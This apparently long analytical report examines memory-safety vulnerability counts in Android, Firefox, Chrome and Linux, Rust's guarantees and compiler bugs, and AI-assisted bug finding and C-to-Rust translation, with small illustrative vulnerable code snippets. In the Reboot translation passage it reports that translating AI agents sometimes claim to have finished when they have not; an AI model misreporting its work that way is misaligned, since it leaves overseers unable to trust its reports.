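Google cites a falling count of memory errors in Android as evidence for memory-safe languages, while Mozilla and the Chrome team cite a surge in fixes as evidence for bug hunting. Neither figure directly measures how many flaws remain or how much harm they do.

Everyone would like to know how many flaws a program contains, but nobody can count them all. The number found depends on how many there are and how hard people look, so it can rise while the number present falls. The number with a CVE also depends on each software maker's rules for publishing. The number that attackers exploit is the closest to actual harm, but it includes only flaws whose exploitation somebody noticed.

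### Whether Rust caused Android's fall

Memory errors in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, and from 76% of vulnerabilities to 24%. A share can fall just because other kinds of bug become more common. Herb Sutter, a leading figure in C++ standardisation, accepts in ACCU's *C++ Safety, In Context* that C++ makes memory errors too easy to write, but he calls the industry's 70% figure for their share of vulnerabilities misleading.

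For Android, the absolute numbers refute this objection. If there had still been 223 memory errors in 2024, their share would have fallen to 24% only if other flaws had increased tenfold, from about 70 to about 700. Other flaws rose to only about 114. Had they not risen at all, the drop in memory errors alone would have reduced the share to 34%.

The absolute number of memory errors found could also have fallen because people searched less. But people were finding more of Android's other flaws than before, and Google was fuzzing more. 2019 may also have been an unusually busy year for bug hunters. But even if they found twice the normal number of memory errors that year, the normal number would have been about 112, and 36 is two-thirds below that.

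The timing of the decline fits a shift to safe languages in general better than a shift to Rust. The yearly count of errors fell from 2019 on, as developers turned to safe languages. About three-quarters of that fall (138 of 187 errors a year) had happened by 2022, when Rust was still a small part of Android's new code, so Java and Kotlin probably did more than Rust in those years.

Google also cited the match with its simulation, but this is weak evidence because the count fell much more steeply than the simulation predicted. If Android's developers had stopped adding memory errors completely in 2019, and the errors had a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, the number found each year would have dropped from 223 to about 67 in 2022 and 30 in 2024. The actual figures were 85 and 36, even though developers were still writing plenty of new C and C++. Either people find Android's memory errors much sooner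 than the simulation assumes, or something besides the choice of language reduced them too.

Hardening and testing are the obvious candidates, since Google improved both over the same period. Fuzzing could explain part of the fall, because an error that developers catch before release never appears in a security bulletin. The hardened allocator is a less likely explanation, because it leaves the error in the code and Google (2026) rates the severity of Android flaws as though the platform's protections were off or bypassed. If Google applied that rule throughout, an error that the allocator blocked would still have counted.

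Comparing Android with an operating system that received the same testing and hardening, but whose developers kept writing C++, would help to separate these causes. The closest available comparison uses figures from around 2020. Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* lists the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety bugs as 66.3% for Apple's iOS 12, 71.5% for macOS Mojave, and about 70% for Chrome and for Microsoft's products. Android's 76% in 2019 was therefore fairly typical. These figures don't show what happened to the other products afterwards, so they can't show how much Android would have improved without the switch.

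Google also collects and classifies the data itself. Outsiders can count the entries in its public bulletins, but the "type" column gives the effect of each flaw, such as privilege escalation, not its cause. They can look for the cause in the CVE catalogue's descriptions, though the fixes for many chip makers' flaws are private. This makes the count harder to check than it first appears, though there is no particular sign that Google misclassified anything.

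Errors per line are better evidence about Rust than the yearly totals. If Android's 5 million lines of Rust had been C++ with even a tenth of the error density Google gives, they would have contained about 500 memory errors. Most of those lines were written after 2022. Much of Rust's benefit was therefore to prevent an increase in errors, which a falling count doesn't measure. Safe languages very probably prevented a large number of memory errors in Android, but the published data aren't enough to determine how much of the fall came from Rust, the older safe languages or better testing.

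### How counting rules change the figures

Chrome's severity rules differ from Android's. Chrome gives a lower rating to bugs that MiraclePtr protects against, which is reasonable because those bugs are less dangerous. As a result, a chart of Chrome's high-severity bugs would show an improvement due to hardening even if the code contained as many errors as before.

CVE counts can also understate how many bugs were found. Firefox 150's advisory put 316 bugs under three CVEs, so anyone who counted CVEs would have missed almost the whole surge. Browser makers have often assigned no CVE to bugs their own staff find. Of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April 2026, outside researchers reported only 41. As companies use AI to do more of the searching themselves, the number of outside reports could stay flat or fall while the companies find far more bugs.

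The trend also depends on which list is used. Stack.watch's *Google Android Mobile operating system*, which tallies CVE entries, shows 491 Android vulnerabilities in 2019, 1,048 in 2022 and 460 in 2025. While this tally more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, Google's count of serious flaws in its bulletins stayed at around 20 a month. The average severity score in the stack.watch list fell from 7.08 to 6.41 over the same period, which suggests that the list was including more minor flaws.

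Even a single bulletin can change after publication. BeyondMachines' *Google Android March 2026 Security Bulletin Patches 129 Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a total of 129, but by late May Google had revised the list five times, and it contained 110 distinct CVEs.

### Why a flaw in a Rust library is more likely to get a CVE

Some rules make Rust look worse than it is. In June 2026 the Rust developer Jakub Beránek argued that CVEs for memory errors mean different things in Rust and in C or C++, because a flaw in a Rust library can earn a CVE where the same flaw in a C library would not. This C function, which repeats a piece of text, shows the difference:

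```c
char *repeat(const char *text, size_t length, size_t times) {
    char *result = malloc(length * times);  // may wrap to a small number
    for (size_t i = 0; i < times; i++)
        memcpy(result + i * length, text, length);
    return result;
}
```

If a program calls a function to repeat a 16-character string 2^60 times, the result needs 2^64 bytes. On a 64-bit computer that number wraps around to zero, so the function reserves almost no memory and then writes far past the end of it. C library developers can state in the manual that callers must not request so much text. A program that does so anyway has a bug, and any CVE would normally be assigned to that program.

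Under Rust's soundness rule, a library is at fault if any call from safe code could cause a memory error, even if no real program has made that call. Rust's `str::repeat` had an overflow of this kind for several versions, and it received a CVE.

without.boats' *What constitutes a vulnerability?*, a post by another Rust developer, makes a similar complaint. Every Rust CVE its author knew of described something that a programmer could do wrong with a library, without using unsafe code. The author thought that publishing these as vulnerabilities gave an overly negative picture of Rust next to C and C++.

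*Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides some support. They studied 186 bug reports, including every Rust CVE for a memory error at the time, and found that many were mild flaws that only let someone write a memory error in safe code.

A commenter called fweimer disputed the distinction in Hacker News' *Memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, a discussion of Beránek's post. He objected that nobody can judge a library flaw in isolation. Rust libraries can also crash unexpectedly when a type doesn't enforce the rules its author intended. He argued that treating such a crash as a vulnerability only creates noise if no application uses the library in a way that triggers it.

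That seems right for deciding which flaws are urgent, but it doesn't remove the bias that Beránek described. If organisations apply the stricter standard to Rust and the looser one to C, a comparison of CVE counts will understate Rust's advantage. Android's comparison is biased in the same direction, since Google fixed the only Rust error in it before release.

### What Android's 2026 bulletins show

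Android's bulletin listed 25 fixes in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android’s October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November. The software can't have become nine times worse in a month. Google's publishing schedule had been uneven for more than a year. SecurityWeek's *Android Update Patches Critical Remote Code Execution Flaw* (2025) called July 2025 the first month in a decade without Android fixes. MalwareTips' *Google addresses 107 Android vulnerabilities, including two zero-days* adds that Google published six fixes that August, none in October, two in November and 107 in December.

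Some of the vulnerabilities in November 2026's total may also have been counted early. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that a quarterly version of Android began reaching Pixel phones on 10 November, a month ahead of schedule.

Grouping the months removes some of this noise. The last three months of 2025 had 109 fixes, while October and November 2026 alone had 241. The increase is therefore real, at least in the number of flaws Google published. It coincided with the wider surge in AI-assisted searching, though the bulletins don't record how people found each flaw.

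The breakdown by component gives a rough idea of where the new entries came from. *Android November Patches Fix 200+ Flaws, Framework RCE Tops* (Ferris, 2026) gives the November figures. The March figures come from Google's revised bulletin, which lists one kernel flaw twice.

| Component | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, which provides functions that apps call | 28 | 65 |
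| System | 18 | 53 |
| Android runtime | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel, chip makers and other suppliers | 65 | 97 |
| Total | 111 | 216 |

Entries in Android's own components rose from 46 to 119, much faster than the rest. The Framework entries can't all be assumed to be logic errors, even though much of that code is in Java. The worst flaw in the November bulletin was in the Framework, and The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) traces it to a heap buffer overflow in a C++ file, `FrameDecoder.cpp`. The critical flaws in MediaTek's modem code were out-of-bounds writes. Memory errors were still among the most serious entries, but we can't tell how many there were from the component alone.

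The CVE descriptions are more useful. The 50 most recent Android records that stack.watch displayed in mid-November were all dated 10 November, and 29 of them (58%) describe memory errors. About half of those 29 errors were in code that encodes or decodes video, and most of the others were in drivers, firmware or communications code. The two flaws with the highest severity scores were a use-after-free and an out-of-bounds write, both memory errors. One of the remaining 21 records describes a logic error in a Rust file that let an attacker weaken stored security policies.

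The 58% share is much higher than Google's figure of under 20% for 2025, but the two cover different code. Google's figure is for the Android platform, while many of the 50 records concern firmware and drivers for particular devices, where C and C++ are still common. The records also all came out on a single day, eight days after the November bulletin, so they can't represent its 216 entries.

Sorting the entries by cause also takes some judgement. One record describes an out-of-bounds read "due to a logic error", which could go in either group. Four of the 29 memory errors have category labels that don't mention memory, such as "Protection Mechanism Failure". In another record, labelled "Buffer Overflow", the program detected an invalid position and stopped with an error, which is what a bounds check is supposed to do. A count based only on the labels would misclassify all of these.

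The records therefore don't show whether memory errors kept their low share of Android's flaws in 2026. Even if the share stayed low, the number of memory errors could have jumped. If a fifth of the 119 entries in Android's own components were memory errors, one bulletin would contain about 24, compared with a projected 36 for the whole of 2024. Such a jump would be compatible with Google's strategy working, provided most of the errors were old.

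### What attackers actually exploited

Far fewer vulnerabilities are exploited than published. Google's large batches of Android fixes since late 2025 included only four flaws that it reported as exploited, or 0.6% of the total:

| Batch | Flaws | Reported as exploited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 107 | 2 |
| March 2026 | 129 | 1 |
| Mid-2026 | 124 | 1 |
| November 2026 | 216 | 0 |
| Quarterly release, December 2026 | 85 | 0 |

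The number of published Android flaws surged in 2026 without a matching rise in known attacks. This is some evidence that Android had not become more dangerous. It doesn't prove that the extra fixes prevented attacks, because attackers might never have exploited most of the flaws.

Google's 2022 breakdown of exploited Android flaws by cause is still the best one. Memory errors accounted for 78% of those flaws, compared with 36% of that year's bulletin entries. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that attackers favoured memory errors.

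Four recent cases are too few to update that figure. Both December 2025 cases were in the Framework; one let attackers read information and the other let them gain privileges. The March case was in a Qualcomm component. Neither a vulnerability's component nor its effect is enough to tell whether a memory error caused it.

Counts of exploited flaws depend on searching too. SecurityWeek notes that Google's researchers often discover these attacks, so a month with few reported attacks may mean that there were fewer attacks or that the researchers missed them. Attacks can also come after a bulletin is published. The Hacker News reported a researcher's description of a bug that let anyone who knew a phone's number crash its calling software with one malformed message, cutting off even emergency calls. A tool for sending the message was already public. The researcher said that phones with Android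 12 and 13 run the same code but don't receive the fix.

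## Whether old code can be searched clean or must be replaced

Mozilla's 2026 fixes will make Firefox safer for long only if they removed a large share of the flaws in its old code. Google's advice to leave old C++ alone depends on a similar assumption, that ordinary bug hunting gradually removes flaws from old code. Long before AI could find bugs, security researchers were arguing about whether this happens.

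### The debate over depletion

In a 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence that searching depletes a program's vulnerabilities. He took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a catalogue run by NIST, the US standards agency, and dated each one by the release of the earliest version it affected. If searching depletes the vulnerabilities in a version, people should find fewer of them as that version ages. He checked four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, and found no clear decline in any. He then grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

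These samples were small. Rescorla had 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD, so he could easily have missed a real decline. When he pooled all the data, discoveries did fall with age, at a rate that implies a mean vulnerability lifetime of about four years. Alexopoulos and colleagues got almost the same figure, 4.1 years, in 2022. But Rescorla treated his figure as the best case for bug hunting, because his records covered only a few years, which made old bugs look rarer than they were.

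He also argued that publishing a vulnerability might do more harm than keeping quiet about it. Suppose that attackers who found the flaw themselves would do harm A in secret, and that attackers do harm B after it becomes public, while users are still installing the fix. Publishing costs B. Keeping quiet costs p × (A + B), where p is the probability that an attacker finds the same flaw independently. Publishing therefore reduces the harm only if

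p × (A + B) > B

The secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much harm as the later ones if p is 10%, but only a quarter as much if p is 80%. Rescorla thought p was low, because two people searching a huge stock of flaws will rarely find the same one. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to responding to them, and noted that automatic updates would strengthen the case for publishing by reducing B.

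Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by dating vulnerabilities more carefully. They used the source history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority, to trace the origin of 140 vulnerabilities. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the 7.5-year study period began in May 1998. Reports of these 87 fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

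The decline was slow, though. The median lifetime of the old vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, and Ozment and Schechter estimated that about a third of them were still undiscovered at the end of the study. Ozment had predicted in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) that depletion would start sooner and go faster. An exponential curve didn't fit the new data. Only one of seven models fitted acceptably, and in that model the rate of finds takes longer to halve each time.

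Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching, so a fall in reports might only mean that people had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because more bugs drew in more people, or because having more people led to more fixes.

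In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs were becoming more secure and that their remaining vulnerabilities were decreasing. But the 20-year-old XSLT bug that AI found in 2026 was in Firefox throughout the Firefox study period, and the data couldn't include it because nobody had found it yet.

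### What decades-old bugs show about decay

The half-life model predicts a few very old bugs. With Firefox's measured mean lifetime of 1,339 days, about one vulnerability in 230 would last 20 years and one in 60 would last 15. With Chromium's 758 days, about one in 500 would last 13 years, the age of the sandbox escape that impressed Chrome's engineers. Developers have added well over a thousand vulnerabilities to each browser, so a few should be that old. Mozilla also chose which bugs to describe in public, and may have picked unusual ones.

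The wider figures are harder to reconcile with the model. In data from Lbath, Suri and colleagues, new CVE entries from January to October 2026 were 2.3 times the 2025 number, but by autumn people were finding severe bugs at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 rate. If AI had sped up the search for every kind of bug equally, finds of all ages should have risen by about the same factor. The two figures cover different months, and people may have deliberately aimed AI at old code. Even so, the figures suggest that old code contained many flaws that earlier methods were bad at finding.

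Measured lifetimes can badly understate how long such flaws survive. Suppose that programmers introduce 100 vulnerabilities at once. Eighty are easy to find and last one year on average, while the other 20 are hard to find and last 20 years. A researcher studies the bugs that people have found after ten years:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found within ten years | 80 | 8 | 88 |
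| Mean lifetime of those found, in years | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| True mean lifetime, in years | 1 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Still in the code | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The researcher measures a mean lifetime of 1.3 years, but 12 of the 100 vulnerabilities remain after ten years. An exponential curve with that mean would leave fewer than one in a thousand. The sample includes only bugs that people found within ten years, so even the hard ones in it look short-lived.

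The old code in this example does mature, going from 100 vulnerabilities when new to 16 after five years, so Google would be right to worry most about new code. But another five years of searching removes only four more. If a new tool then made the hard bugs as easy to find as the others, searchers would go from finding fewer than one a year to finding nearly eight in the first year, all of them at least ten years old.

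### Whether the finds are tailing off

If AI is using up the old flaws, the surge should fade. Mozilla publishes a security advisory with each version of Firefox, so the CVE entries in those advisories give a rough series over time. The intervals below start from the advisory for Firefox 151, published on 19 May.

| Firefox version | Date in 2026 | Weeks since previous version | CVE entries | Entries per week |
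|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 16 June | 4 | 42 | 10.5 |
| 153 | 21 July | 5 | 63 | 12.6 |
| 154 | 18 August | 4 | 58 | 14.5 |
| 155 | 1 September | 2 | about 28 | about 14 |

The June count is from Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026). The September figure is an estimate based on the CVE numbers, which run from CVE-2026-84117 in Mozilla's September advisory to at least Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-84144* (2026). Firefox 155 came out only two weeks after 154, so its lower total isn't a sign of decline. The weekly rate rose over the summer and then held steady.

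These entries mostly reflect what outsiders reported. Mozilla's July advisory groups an unstated number of internally found bugs into three entries, and its August advisory groups more into four. In August, Mozilla's fuzzing team reported only four of the 54 flaws that got their own entries, while one OpenAI researcher reported five. The series shows that outsiders were still finding many bugs, but Mozilla's own finds could have fallen sharply or doubled without changing the series much. In August, Mozilla also changed the label on the grouped entries from memory safety bugs to "internally found bugs", so they can now include other kinds of flaw.

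Chrome's figures count individual fixes and do show a drop. Google fixed an average of 536 security bugs per version in Chrome 149 and 150, then 370 in the next version, a 31% drop. The 370 fixes were still about eight times the average for the 23 versions before the surge, and one release is too little to establish a trend.

Linux kernel developers have seen a similar flood. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a developer who posts as wtarreau said that the kernel's private list for security reports had received two or three a week two years earlier. Over the following year this rose to about ten a week, and the increase was made up of worthless AI-written reports. By March 2026 the list was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them. He suspected that people were reporting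 bugs faster than programmers were writing them, and hoped that the kernel was "purging a long backlog".

He couldn't say how long that would take, but expected a mess that might last a few years. Another developer replied that the backlog would shrink only if maintainers examined new code just as closely before accepting it. A third commenter noted that about 1,300 known issues were still open on the dashboard of syzbot, Google's kernel fuzzer.

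The kernel team had also begun to receive duplicate reports every day, which wtarreau said had never happened before. The duplicates weaken Rescorla's argument for keeping quiet, because they mean the chance of rediscovery, p, is now much higher, at least for bugs that AI can find. An attacker with a similar model may well find the same flaw.

Duplicates can also help estimate how many bugs are left. Suppose two teams search the same code independently and each finds 100 bugs. If 50 of those bugs are the same, each team has found about half of the bugs, and the total is about 200. If only five are the same, the total is about 2,000. Teams that use similar models will overlap more than independent teams would, and neither will find the hardest bugs, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

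Even a lasting fall in the number of bugs found wouldn't prove that the code was clean. Searchers might have found only the bugs that current models can detect, and discoveries also slow down when each further bug takes more work to find, as happens with fuzzers. Early in 2026, Mythos Preview found 271 security bugs in Firefox soon after Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22. Mozilla had improved its pipeline and searched more widely in the meantime, so the model wasn't the only difference, but the first search had ended with many bugs still unfound.

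A fairer test would be to run each new model on code that hasn't changed since the last search, and to spend the same amount each time. If the old flaws are running out, a stronger model should find few serious bugs there, and most of the bugs it finds across the whole program should be in recent code. If it finds another batch of decades-old bugs, the lull was only a pause between models. Mozilla's advisories don't give the age of each bug or the cost of finding it, so outsiders can't use them to run this test.

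### A proof that vulnerabilities are infinite

Holley's claim that "the defects are finite" seems to conflict with a proof by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) in *Vulnerability Abundance*. They wrote a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory, which starts with 11 vulnerabilities. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more, such as a buffer overflow with a slightly larger buffer. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, and k has no upper limit. *Vulnerability Abundance* argues that each one could get its own CVE, because it is in a separate component and developers could fix it without touching the others.

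The program can keep adding vulnerabilities only because it keeps adding code. After any number of runs, it contains a finite number of vulnerabilities, all in known places. A given version of Firefox has a fixed number of lines, so developers can make only a finite number of separate fixes to it. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos expected the objection that we can learn nothing about programmers' mistakes from flaws made on purpose, and answered that they were proving only that such a program can exist.

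They took up the topic because the security researcher Dan Geer had asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each fix makes a program noticeably safer if vulnerabilities are sparse, but is almost irrelevant if they are dense, even if the total is finite. The duplicate bug reports for the Linux kernel are better evidence on this than the proof is. People who search independently keep finding the same bugs, so the bugs that current models can find are probably fairly sparse, though the bugs these models can't find may not be.

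### Whether AI translation changes the advice to leave old code alone

Google's advice also depended on the cost of rewriting. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a talk about the US military research programme he manages, Wallach cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line. AI can produce a first version for far less. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) spent between $460 and $1,780 translating each of six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, or somewhere between 2 and 30 cents a line. That doesn't include the work of making the translations fit for real use.

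The six programs were interpreters, which run code written in another language and often handle code from strangers. The researchers' system, Reboot, first removes features from the C program until almost nothing is left. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the simplest version could do little more than print text. AI agents translate that version into Rust, then restore the features one at a time, testing the program after each addition. When they added regular expressions, which search text for patterns, the translation passed 122 of 168 tests at first and all 168 after several more attempts. Other agents check the results, because the translating agents sometimes report that they have finished when they haven't. Each program took 28 to 90 hours, and a person had to intervene 1 to 11 times, for about five minutes each time.

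Every translation passed all the tests that the agents could see, but only 62% to 92% of the separate tests that the researchers had hidden from them. Most of the Rust programs took 28–51% longer to run than the originals. But translation removed memory errors. When the researchers put 20 of mujs's past CVEs back into the C code before translating it, the Rust version had none of the buffer overflows or use-after-free errors among them.

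*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could translate 2,653 C programs into Rust. The best, GPT-4o, translated 54% of them successfully, and 80% when it could repair its mistakes. That model is now old, so current ones would probably do better. However, *SafeTrans* also found that some types of vulnerability in the C code remained in the Rust.

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite in Rust of giflib, a C library for GIF images that other software depends on. Google checked the new version with differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and reports any difference in behavior. An ordinary fuzzer mostly detects crashes, but a differential fuzzer can also detect a wrong image by comparing the new version's output with the old one's. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical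 C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version was as fast as the original, though the project showed that AI translations still need human oversight.

The old version's answer can itself be the bug. This C program, adapted from one of Wallach's examples, is supposed to open a door only for someone with the password:

```c
char typed[8];
int ok = 0;
strcpy(typed, argv[1]);             // copies input of any length
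if (!strcmp(typed, "letmein")) ok = 1;
if (ok) open_door();
```

If the compiler places `ok` just after `typed`, a long wrong password overwrites `ok` with a nonzero value, and the door opens. A translation that matched the C program on every input would let the intruder in too. A good translation has to behave differently here, so someone has to decide which differences are improvements and which are mistakes.

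Wallach's programme, TRACTOR, faces this problem when comparing translation tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of small C programs and three larger projects, with some of the tests hidden from the teams. A translation counts as correct if it gives the same output, error messages and return code as the original on every test. The automatic score leaves out inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour, such as the long password. The benchmark also measures speed, how natural the Rust is, and how much of it needs `unsafe`.

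The last of these is hard to judge automatically. A Rust library that replaces a C library needs some unsafe code so that existing C programs can call it. Ideally, that code is just a thin wrapper around safe Rust. One team's tool wrote a safe function and then an unsafe wrapper that did the whole job without calling the safe function.

Okhravi and colleagues point out that their measure of correctness is only as good as the tests. *RustAssure* (2025) likewise criticizes unit tests for leaving significant parts of large programs untested. Wallach thinks it is even harder to produce evidence that two programs are equivalent than to translate the code, because old programs often lack good tests. He thinks developers will need a lot of such evidence before they give up C code that works. IFP, a US think tank that wants AI to help secure 100 million lines of critical code, argues that the main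 limit is now the time people need for review.

Mathematical proof could replace some of that review. Runtime Verification (2026), a company that specialises in such proofs, rewrote a piece of the Linux kernel in Rust and compared it with the original C by differential fuzzing. It then converted the Rust into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the code is safe for every possible input. Such a proof is much easier to produce for a small parser than for a browser.

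Some developers have already decided that a full rewrite is worthwhile. Bun's developers used AI to rewrite the program, which runs JavaScript, in Rust because many of its bugs were use-after-free and similar errors. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, rewrites on this scale used to be a terrible idea because they took so long.

Translation removes memory errors that no searcher has found, including the 12 hard ones in the earlier example, but it also adds new bugs. A translation that fails a twelfth of its hidden tests has many of them. Few would be memory errors, but some could be vulnerabilities of other kinds. They would be in new code that nobody has searched yet, and Google expects most vulnerabilities to be in new code.

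The best candidates for rewriting are therefore small libraries that read files from strangers and whose new versions developers can easily test against the original. giflib is a good example. Wallach would start with parsers, which he says are arguably the source of 80% of the CVEs in C and C++ programs. For code like a browser engine, with millions of closely connected lines, AI bug hunting is still the quicker way to make users safer. Each old bug it removes also reduces the benefit of a later rewrite.

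## How far a safe language's guarantee reaches

Rust guarantees that a program written entirely in safe Rust, including one translated from C, has no memory errors if the compiler, the standard library and every unsafe block the program depends on are correct. Most Rust programs use libraries that contain unsafe code, so these blocks usually include other people's.

While these conditions hold, the guarantee covers every input, including those no fuzzer would try. If any condition fails, so does the guarantee. Bae, Kim and colleagues point out in *RUDRA* that a single bug in any unsafe code breaks the guarantee for the whole program. An attacker still has to get the program to run the faulty code in the right way, so the bug doesn't necessarily make the program easy to attack.

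The guarantee also covers only what the program itself does to its memory. Linux has a special file, `/proc/self/mem`, that represents a program's own memory, and a Rust program can write to it with ordinary safe functions. Rust's documentation puts such writes outside the guarantee.

### Unsafe blocks and the Linux kernel's first Rust CVE

*Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) notes that, if the compiler is correct, undefined behaviour in Rust can come only from unsafe code. Programmers do make mistakes in unsafe code. RustSec, a public database of security problems in Rust libraries, has more than 900 entries, and *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (Paaßen and Davi, 2026) reports that at least 230 of them are memory errors in unsafe code.

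In Android, about 4% of the Rust is inside unsafe blocks. The Linux kernel needs such blocks too, and in December 2025 its Rust code received its first CVE, CVE-2025-68260. The bug was in the Rust version of Binder, which carries messages between Android's apps and system services. Binder kept some of its records in a linked list, in which each entry stores the addresses of its neighbours. To remove an entry, a thread has to change those addresses, so two threads must never do it at once. The bug allowed exactly that:

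1. One thread locked the list, moved all the entries to a temporary list and released the lock.
2. It started working through the temporary list without a lock.
3. Another thread locked the original list and removed an entry that was now in the temporary one.
4. Both threads changed the same addresses, which corrupted the list and could crash the kernel.

The removal in step 3 was an unsafe operation. In a comment beside it, the programmer had explained that it was sound because an entry could only be in its owner's list or in no list. The comment left out the temporary list. Developers fixed the bug by changing the function that created that list, without changing the unsafe line. A reviewer who read only the unsafe blocks would have found a plausible explanation and no visible mistake.

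### Misplaced trust in the standard library

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* counts about 7,500 unsafe functions in Rust's standard library, and another 3,000 safe functions that use unsafe code internally. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory errors in this library with an AI vulnerability scanner, and that a program with no unsafe code of its own could trigger some of them. Bae traces the errors to three patterns of misplaced trust.

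One is trusting other code not to panic. A panic is how Rust stops when it meets an error it can't continue from, such as an out-of-bounds position. On the way out, the program normally releases everything that its functions still own. This invented function replaces a value with a new one computed from it:

```rust
fn update<T>(slot: &mut T, f: fn(T) -> T) {
    unsafe {
        let old = std::ptr::read(slot);  // a second copy of the same value
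        let new = f(old);                // runs code the caller supplied
        std::ptr::write(slot, new);      // overwrites the first copy
    }
}
```

Suppose the value is a piece of text. After the first line of the block, `old` and `slot` both hold the address of the same memory. This is normally harmless because `f` uses up one copy and the last line overwrites the other. But if `f` panics, the program releases the text while leaving `f` and never reaches the last line. `slot` still holds the old address, so its owner releases the same memory again, a double free. The caller wrote only safe code, so the fault is in `update`.

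Unsafe code can also mistakenly assume that users' code is correct. Rust's `BTreeMap` keeps its entries sorted by calling a comparison function that programmers can write for their own types. A faulty function might indicate both that A comes before B and that B comes before A. *How Safe and Unsafe Interact*, a chapter of Rust's guide to unsafe code, explains that unsafe code relying on such a function must not corrupt memory even if the results are wrong, though the map may end up in a nonsensical order.

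A bug in Rust's standard library once broke the language's memory-safety guarantee. The function for joining pieces of text measured the length of each piece, reserved enough space, and then fetched each piece again to copy it. A badly written type could supply a shorter text the second time, leaving part of the result filled with whatever that memory had held before. Developers fixed the bug, CVE-2020-36323, in 2021.

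The remaining pattern is trusting the underlying system. For example, if the library asks the operating system to fill a buffer and accepts the reported number of bytes without checking it, a wrong number could make the program read past the end of the buffer. Bae describes the first two patterns as familiar but still difficult, and bugs at the boundary with the system as now within reach. He still thinks Rust's high standard is worth keeping.

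### A compiler bug more than seven years old

Xu and colleagues found in 2020 that every memory error in their sample needed unsafe code except one, which was due to a compiler bug. AI has since found many more bugs of that sort. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of searching with language models. In one, the model tries to prove informally that a program is correct, and a step that it can't prove may point to a bug. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that the company asked Claude for such a proof about safe Rust and got several dozen flaws instead. One was a five-line safe program that reads released memory. In outline, with illustrative syntax, it works like this:

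```rust
let mut grid = [[Box::new(7)]];  // one row, holding one number on the heap
let r = &mut grid[0][{
    let [row] = grid;            // take the row out of the grid
    drop(row);                   // release it, and the number with it
    0                            // the block's result: position 0
}];
println!("{}", r);               // reads released memory
```

The second pair of square brackets contains a block of code instead of a plain number, which Rust allows. The program first selects the row `grid[0]`, then runs the block to get the item's index. The block also frees the row, so `r` ends up pointing to item 0 of a row that no longer exists.

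A program can legally take a row out of a grid if nothing uses the row afterwards, and it can legally borrow an item from a row that is still there. The compiler should reject the combination, but the borrow checker, which enforces the borrowing rules, never connects the two steps. In Microsoft's Edge bugs, too, a step in the middle of an operation undid something that the rest of the operation relied on.

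Rust developers traced the bug to a version of the compiler from 23 April 2019, which enabled a new way of tracking how long references last. The bug was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar ones.

Another flaw turned up in October. In *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, jsnell created an empty container whose type accepts only data that lasts for the program's whole run, but the compiler let the program put in a reference to a short-lived piece of text. When the program destroyed the container, the container's clean-up code copied the reference to a global list. The program then released the text and later printed different text through the stale reference. Owen (2026) reports in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that the flaw is 11 years old and that the Rust project says exploiting it would take deliberately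 malicious clean-up code.

Anthropic likewise calls its findings bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. Programmers rarely trigger them by accident, or someone would have noticed sooner. The bugs matter more to anyone who relies on the compiler to contain untrusted code, such as a service that runs strangers' Rust programs inside its own process. An attacker could also hide code that exploits one of these bugs in a contribution to a shared library, where reviewers looking for the word `unsafe` would miss it.

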